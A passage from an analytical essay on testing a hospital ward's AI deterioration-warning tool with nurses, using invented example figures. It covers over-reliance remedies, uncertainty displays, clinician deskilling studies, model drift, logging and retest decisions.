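Before anything fails, the hospital should also assess the teams' capacity to adapt. Lematta and colleagues argue for measuring teamwork under normal conditions as well as during disruptions. They compared two teams and found that the better one's turn-taking was more structured. Two teams provide only weak evidence, but the finding fits Woods's claim that the capacity to adapt has to exist before the surprise.

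The objection is strongest for teams that pass the test, because a ward that recovers quickly from a planned failure may still collapse in an unexpected one. But if nurses take two hours to notice that every blood result on the screen is a day old, when the fault is simple and staffing is adequate, they are unlikely to do better with a less familiar fault and fewer staff. The hospital can act on that result without first agreeing on a definition of resilience.

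## Acting on the results and keeping them valid in use

After testing, the hospital can release the tool for all patients, release it for only some, send it back for redesign, or reject it. The choice depends on whether nurses with the tool do at least as well as nurses alone in each condition. Where they don't, it also depends on whether the hospital can identify the affected patients in advance.

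### Release, narrow, redesign or reject

The ward tool (an invented example with invented numbers) is a good candidate for release to a narrower group of patients. Nurses using it judge 70.2% of patients on beta-blockers correctly, compared with 80% without it. If 60 of 1,000 patients take beta-blockers, switching the tool off for them reduces the wrong decisions in that group from about 18 to 12, without changing anything for the other patients.

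But if the drug chart is out of date for one in five of these patients, the tool will still judge 12 of the 60. The tester should therefore test the exclusion too, using some charts that are deliberately out of date.

Redesign makes sense when somebody can fix the cause of the failure and the tool works well enough elsewhere to justify a second round of testing. The hospital should reject the tool if staff can't tell beforehand which patients it will fail on, or if those are the patients the hospital wanted it for. A heart hospital, for example, would gain little from a tool it had to switch off for most of its patients.

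In AI Frontiers, the developers of Joint Activity Testing write that they want to make such tests possible earlier in development, before changes become too expensive. A hospital can test early and cheaply by trying printed mock-ups of a new screen with a few nurses before the supplier builds it.

Different failures need different remedies, and different evidence that the remedy worked:

| What the test found | Possible remedy | What would show that it worked |
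|---|---|---|
| The model is weak in a group the hospital can identify | Switch it off for that group, or retrain it | On fresh cases, the group does at least as well as with nurses alone, and no other group does worse |
| Nurses give up right answers for the tool's wrong ones | Ask for their judgement first, or change the screen | Fewer such changes, with no fall in the mistakes the tool helps them correct |
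| Nurses ignore correct warnings | Cut false alarms, or show the readings behind a warning | They act on more correct warnings but no more wrong ones |
| Nurses and tool miss the same patients | Add a blood test or a second opinion | Nurses find more of the patients whom both used to miss |
| Nurses take hours to notice a fault | An automatic fault alarm and a fallback routine | Faster recovery, including from a fault they haven't practised |

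### What a remedy costs when the AI is right

Many remedies make people check more, so they reject more of the AI's wrong answers but also more of its right ones. Suppose a caution on the screen raises the share of decisions nurses get right from 30% to 50% when the tool is wrong, but lowers it from 97% to 94% when the tool is right. Where the tool is 60% accurate, joint accuracy rises by 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 3 = 6.2 points. Where it is 90% accurate, joint accuracy falls by 0.7 points. The break-even point is about 87%, so the hospital should show the caution only in conditions where the tool is less accurate than that.

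A trial of a remedy therefore has to measure both reliance rates. Measuring how many AI errors people caught is not enough, and neither is measuring how often they switched to the AI's answer, a common measure described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). The hospital should assign nurses at random to the old or the new arrangement, give both groups the same cases, and compare the two rates across the groups.

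### Deciding first, or asking for advice

Making people decide before they see the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment with 199 participants in which cognitive forcing led to less over-reliance than simpler screens that explained the AI's answer. Participants liked the more demanding designs less, and a hospital should expect tired nurses to look for ways around them.

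Deciding first may also reduce the benefit of good advice. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with a language model customised to work with clinicians. Clinicians scored 9.9 points higher than those using conventional resources when the AI gave its opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when they gave theirs first. The difference of about three points could be chance (p = 0.22). Calculated from that p-value, the true effect of deciding first could range from a slight gain to a loss of nearly eight points. These results are averages over all the advice, so they don't show whether deciding first protected anyone from a wrong answer.

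On routine rounds, nurses can form their own judgment before the AI influences it if the screen hides the risk score until they have entered their level of concern. They can't do this when an alarm has called them to the bed.

Giving advice only on request may be a gentler safeguard, because people who have to ask for advice might treat it as one opinion among several, but in one trial it clearly didn't remove the effect of bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, tested physicians in Pakistan who had received AI training and could choose whether to consult a language model. One group got error-free advice and the other got some erroneous advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the first group scored 84.9% and the second about 14 points less. The newsletter calls this a reduction "from AI exposure", but the trial's abstract, *Automation Bias in Large Language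 Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, says the comparison was with error-free AI advice, so some of the 14 points may be help that the second group didn't get. The trial had no group that received advice automatically, so we can't tell whether making advice optional reduced the effect of the errors.

On a hospital ward, showing the AI's advice only on request could lose much of its benefit in cases where the AI is right. A nurse asks about patients who worry her, but the tool is most useful for patients who are getting worse without worrying anyone. Advice on request works much better for a second opinion on a diagnosis than for an alarm.

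### Showing uncertainty and giving reasons

One experiment reviewed in *First Impressions* (2026) found that a confidence score can help people adjust their trust in a model. Whether the score improves decisions depends on how many of the model's errors it marks as uncertain. Suppose a tool marks 200 of its 1,000 answers as uncertain. Without the marks, nurses would decide correctly on 30% of the tool's errors and 97% of its correct answers. With them, nurses would decide correctly on 60% of the marked errors but only 20% of the unmarked ones, because the absence of a mark reassures them. When the tool is right, they would decide correctly on 92% of marked answers and 98% of unmarked ones.

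If 60 of the tool's 100 errors are marked, nurses make about 15 more right decisions than before. If only 20 are marked, as random marking would produce, nurses make about four fewer right decisions than before. The tool can be confident about a bleeding patient on beta-blockers, so the hospital should check whether the tool's known errors are marked before it shows the marks to nurses.

Explanations work less well than their popularity suggests. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians and found that their accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted the model's correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% without one. But physicians who were initially right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with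 a citation, compared with 92% without one.

Taking these figures at face value, a citation gains 43 points in cases where the model could correct a physician and loses 57 in cases where it could mislead one. Citations therefore help overall only if the first kind of case is at least 1.3 times as common as the second. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and some may have rated a source as supportive because they had already accepted the advice.

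*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, so they were slightly able to tell the two apart. Richer presentation changed how often they followed the AI, but it didn't help them tell good advice from bad. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring and found that written reasoning increased over-reliance, but highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. Similarly, persuasive text made wrong advice more harmful in the earlier trials with medical students and members of the public.

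However, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a 2026 experiment in which radiologists performed best, and relied on the model more appropriately, when it showed step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Perhaps the steps give an expert something specific to check, though a ward nurse with thirty seconds may not check them. A hospital should test each explanation format separately on cases where the tool is wrong.

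### Handing over cases and training people

A tool can also hand unfamiliar cases to a person, and the earlier tests of abstention show how that affects accuracy and workload. Less obviously, it may change how nurses treat the remaining advice. They may give it more weight because they assume the tool advises only when its confidence is high, or they may come to see the tool as unreliable and accept less of its correct advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses a design that a hospital could copy. The AI advises one group on all eight tasks and sometimes withholds advice from the other. All the advice is correct, so any difference in acceptance comes from the withholding. The hospital would need to add some wrong advice to test whether withholding also leads people to accept more errors.

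Managers will probably try training people on AI errors first. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The physicians in the 2025 trial had AI training and still did worse with erroneous advice, although the trial had no untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat. The reasoning tutorial described earlier had no clear effect on accuracy when the advice was misleading.

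General training in resilience at work has a small effect that fades. Liu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the effect was 0.26 standard deviations soon after training and 0.07 later. If the effect of training on AI errors fades in the same way, a hospital needs to repeat the training. The training also needs to include plenty of correct AI advice, or nurses will learn to distrust the tool.

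Making it easier to disagree with an AI may be cheaper than training people to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when a correction took extra effort. If a nurse has to fill in four boxes to dismiss a low risk score but can accept it with one click, the hospital should remove the boxes. Nurses will probably also override more correct advice when overriding is easier, so this change needs the same two-sided test as the others.

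None of these remedies is reliable enough to justify keeping a tool on in a condition where it makes nurses perform worse. Switching it off in that condition should come first, because that does not depend on anyone's attention.

### Is it enough to fix what the tests found?

The Ohio State researchers argue in AI Frontiers that patching alone does not make a system safer, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can create new ones. They want evaluations to focus on helping people recognise unexpected AI failures and recover from them.

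The beta-blocker failure shows why patching is still worthwhile. The tool catches 21 of the 60 deteriorations a year in patients on beta-blockers. A patch that raised this to 48 would produce 27 more timely warnings, and it would work however tired the nurses were. Suppose that training instead helped nurses find an extra tenth of the 100 patients the tool misses each year. That would be ten patients, fewer than the patch would catch. But later patches may help less, because the 39 misses in patients on beta-blockers have one cause, while the other 61 may have dozens. The second patch might catch three more patients and the third only one, so after the first patch or two, training could do more good.

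The warning about side effects is also realistic. If retraining made the model respond less to a fast pulse, its hit rate for the other 940 patients might fall by three percentage points, adding about 28 misses and canceling out the gain.

The researchers claim only that patching isn't enough, which seems right. Their alternative, preparing staff to recover from failures, is less well supported. It depends on hospital staff recognising wrong predictions, which participants in the researchers' own nursing study did not do reliably. AI Frontiers doesn't compare spending on patches with spending on recovery. The sensible order is to patch failures that share a common cause, rerun the whole test to look for side effects, and spend the remaining money on the ward's ability to cope when the AI fails.

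### When the organisation isn't up to it

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, makes a stronger demand. In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), he argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. His model is the high-reliability organisation, one that runs dangerous systems with very few errors. Researchers have attributed that record to five practices:

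- preoccupation with failure, including the study of near misses;
- reluctance to settle for a simple interpretation;
- a small group that always knows the current state of operations;
- practice at improvising when something surprising happens;
- authority for anyone to raise an alarm and halt the work.

Dietterich's example is face recognition. At 15 public events, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were false. He thinks a police force could handle this if someone checked every alarm and others looked for patterns in the errors. An officer with a body camera, facing someone believed to be armed, has no time for these checks. Dietterich finds it hard to imagine an organisation that would make face recognition safe in that situation.

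Refusing the tool, though, doesn't make the organisation any more reliable. If an understaffed ward finds only 60% of its deteriorating patients without the tool, even a mediocre tool may save lives. In the earlier formula, the lower the unaided rate, the less accurate the tool had to be to break even. Dietterich would presumably reply that technology magnifies an organisation's failures, and that a ward that can't check alarms can't notice when the tool has gone wrong either.

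The five practices also come from studies of successful organisations, so it is hard to know whether they caused the success. His rule is most convincing where a wrong answer leads straight to irreversible harm and nobody has time to check. For the ward, it suggests testing whether the staffing plan gives nurses enough time to check alarms. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check and a nurse gets six in a shift, she needs an hour. If the hospital can't provide that hour, the joint result from a quiet test room won't apply.

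### Why results expire

A test result describes one version of a tool, used by particular people on particular patients. All three change.

The National Academies warned that patients and equipment change gradually. The 2022 committee also describes concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes even if the inputs look the same. For example, if the ward starts giving antibiotics earlier, a fever that used to precede a collapse may now precede a recovery. The tool's inputs would still be within their usual ranges, so monitoring the inputs alone would miss the change.

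The supplier also changes the model. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland defence laboratory, points out that a system that keeps learning has no "final delivery" and needs testing throughout its life.

People may lose practice too. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then had it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at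 least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study's design can't show that the AI caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Hurrying may explain the fall, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

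Doctors with the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill, or something else lowered detection in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the largest falls, at the centres that had started highest, could be partly regression to the mean. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

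Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. In their trial, 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using an AI, while using it, and after its removal. The outcome was the share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
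|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's result after the AI was removed differed clearly from its starting point. The study isn't an exact replication of the Polish one, in which doctors worked without the AI on some days and with it on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so any effect might have worn off. The Norwegian measure also excludes small polyps, and the estimate for experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall of about five points.

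Other studies are more reassuring, though no more conclusive. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, but the doctors may have improved over time for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees taught with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A hospital has enough reason to measure whether its nurses are losing skill, though it can't assume that they will.

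### What to log and when to retest

The National Academies recommended a repository in which users record erroneous, unusual and unexpected behaviour, a process for tracking software changes, and feedback from users after updates. For the ward tool, with thresholds that are again invented, the plan might look like this:

| What to log | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|
| Every deterioration, whether or not the tool warned | 33 or more misses in a quarter |
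| Overrides, and what happened to the patient | The rate rises or falls by a third |
| Near misses, where a nurse caught what the tool missed | Two with the same cause |
| Patients or readings outside the described domain | More than 5% of patients in a month |
| Changes to the model, screen, laboratory, treatment rules or staffing | Any change that could alter the inputs, the answers or what nurses do with them |

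With 250 deteriorations a quarter and a normal miss rate of 10%, a trigger set at 33 misses would go off by chance about once in four years. If the miss rate rose to 15%, it would go off in about four quarters out of five. The trigger can't work for rare groups, such as patients with pacemakers, so someone should read the record of every miss in those groups.

The hospital also has to count patients who needed urgent treatment on the ward, not only those who reached intensive care. A good warning may prevent a collapse, and counting only intensive care patients would leave out these successes. The hit rate would then seem to fall as nurses got better at using the tool.

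A hospital should track outcomes alongside override rates. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, but its advice was correct in more than two-thirds of those cases. A falling override rate could mean that the tool has improved or that nurses have stopped checking its advice. The hospital also can't assume that nurses will notice from experience when the tool gets worse, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. A reviewer should therefore check a random sample of accepted advice each month, as well as the overrides. The hospital should also be suspicious of a month without any near misses, which high-reliability organisations treat as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.

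Drills show how the ward copes without the tool. Liu and colleagues recommend periodic unaided tasks for less experienced workers, and rehearsals in which the AI is unavailable or gives degraded output. If 30 nurses each judge ten recorded patients without the tool every six months, the 300 judgements take about 25 hours in total and give a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. That is enough to detect a fall in the ward's accuracy from 80% to 70%, but ten judgements are too few to detect the same fall in one nurse's accuracy. In a live drill, the nurses' screens go blank for two hours while a senior nurse watches the tool in another room and steps in if a patient is in danger.

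Drills may measure a loss of skill without preventing it. After the Polish study, experts quoted by The Decoder called for regular practice without AI, but the doctors in that study already performed 47% of their later examinations unassisted. If the AI caused their decline in skill, alternating days with and without AI wasn't enough to prevent it.

### A retest decision for the ward tool

Suppose the hospital uses version 4.2 for everyone except patients on beta-blockers. The supplier then offers version 4.3, which it has retrained on more heart patients, and says it catches 2% more deteriorations. The screen is the same. The hospital runs both versions overnight on last year's 1,000 deteriorations:

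| Patients | Number | Caught by 4.2 | Caught by 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On beta-blockers | 60 | 21 | 48 |
| Others with blood results over six hours old | 100 | 75 | 56 |
| All others | 840 | 804 | 816 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 920 |

The supplier's claim is true, but the new version is worse than 4.2 for patients with old blood results. It misses 22 of these patients whom 4.2 caught and catches three whom 4.2 missed. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 6,000 tests, so the weakness is almost certainly real.

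We can estimate the effect on patients by assuming that the nurses' reliance rates are still 97% and 30%, and that they get 80% of decisions right in every group when working alone. Using 4.3 for everyone would then mean about two more right decisions a year for patients on beta-blockers, eight more for the 840, and 13 fewer for those with old blood results, leaving the ward slightly worse off than it is now. If the hospital instead switched 4.3 off whenever the blood results were more than six hours old, those patients would do about as well as they do today, and the ward would gain about ten right decisions a year.

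Two of those ten depend on using the tool for patients on beta-blockers. Catching 48 of 60 cases shows, with 95% confidence, only that the tool catches at least about 70%, which is below the break-even point of about 75%. The hospital may also have sent the supplier the records of the 39 patients whom version 4.2 missed, in which case version 4.3 could have learned those cases. The hospital should keep the tool off for this group until it can test the tool on cases the supplier has never seen.

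Because the screen hasn't changed and the tool is only slightly more accurate for the 840, the hospital can skip a full joint test. But nurses have never dealt with a tool that stops monitoring a patient in the middle of a shift because the laboratory is late. Before installing 4.3, the hospital should put 20 nurses through a half-hour simulation of this and count how many go back to watching the patient themselves. If most of them don't, the hospital should stay with 4.2.
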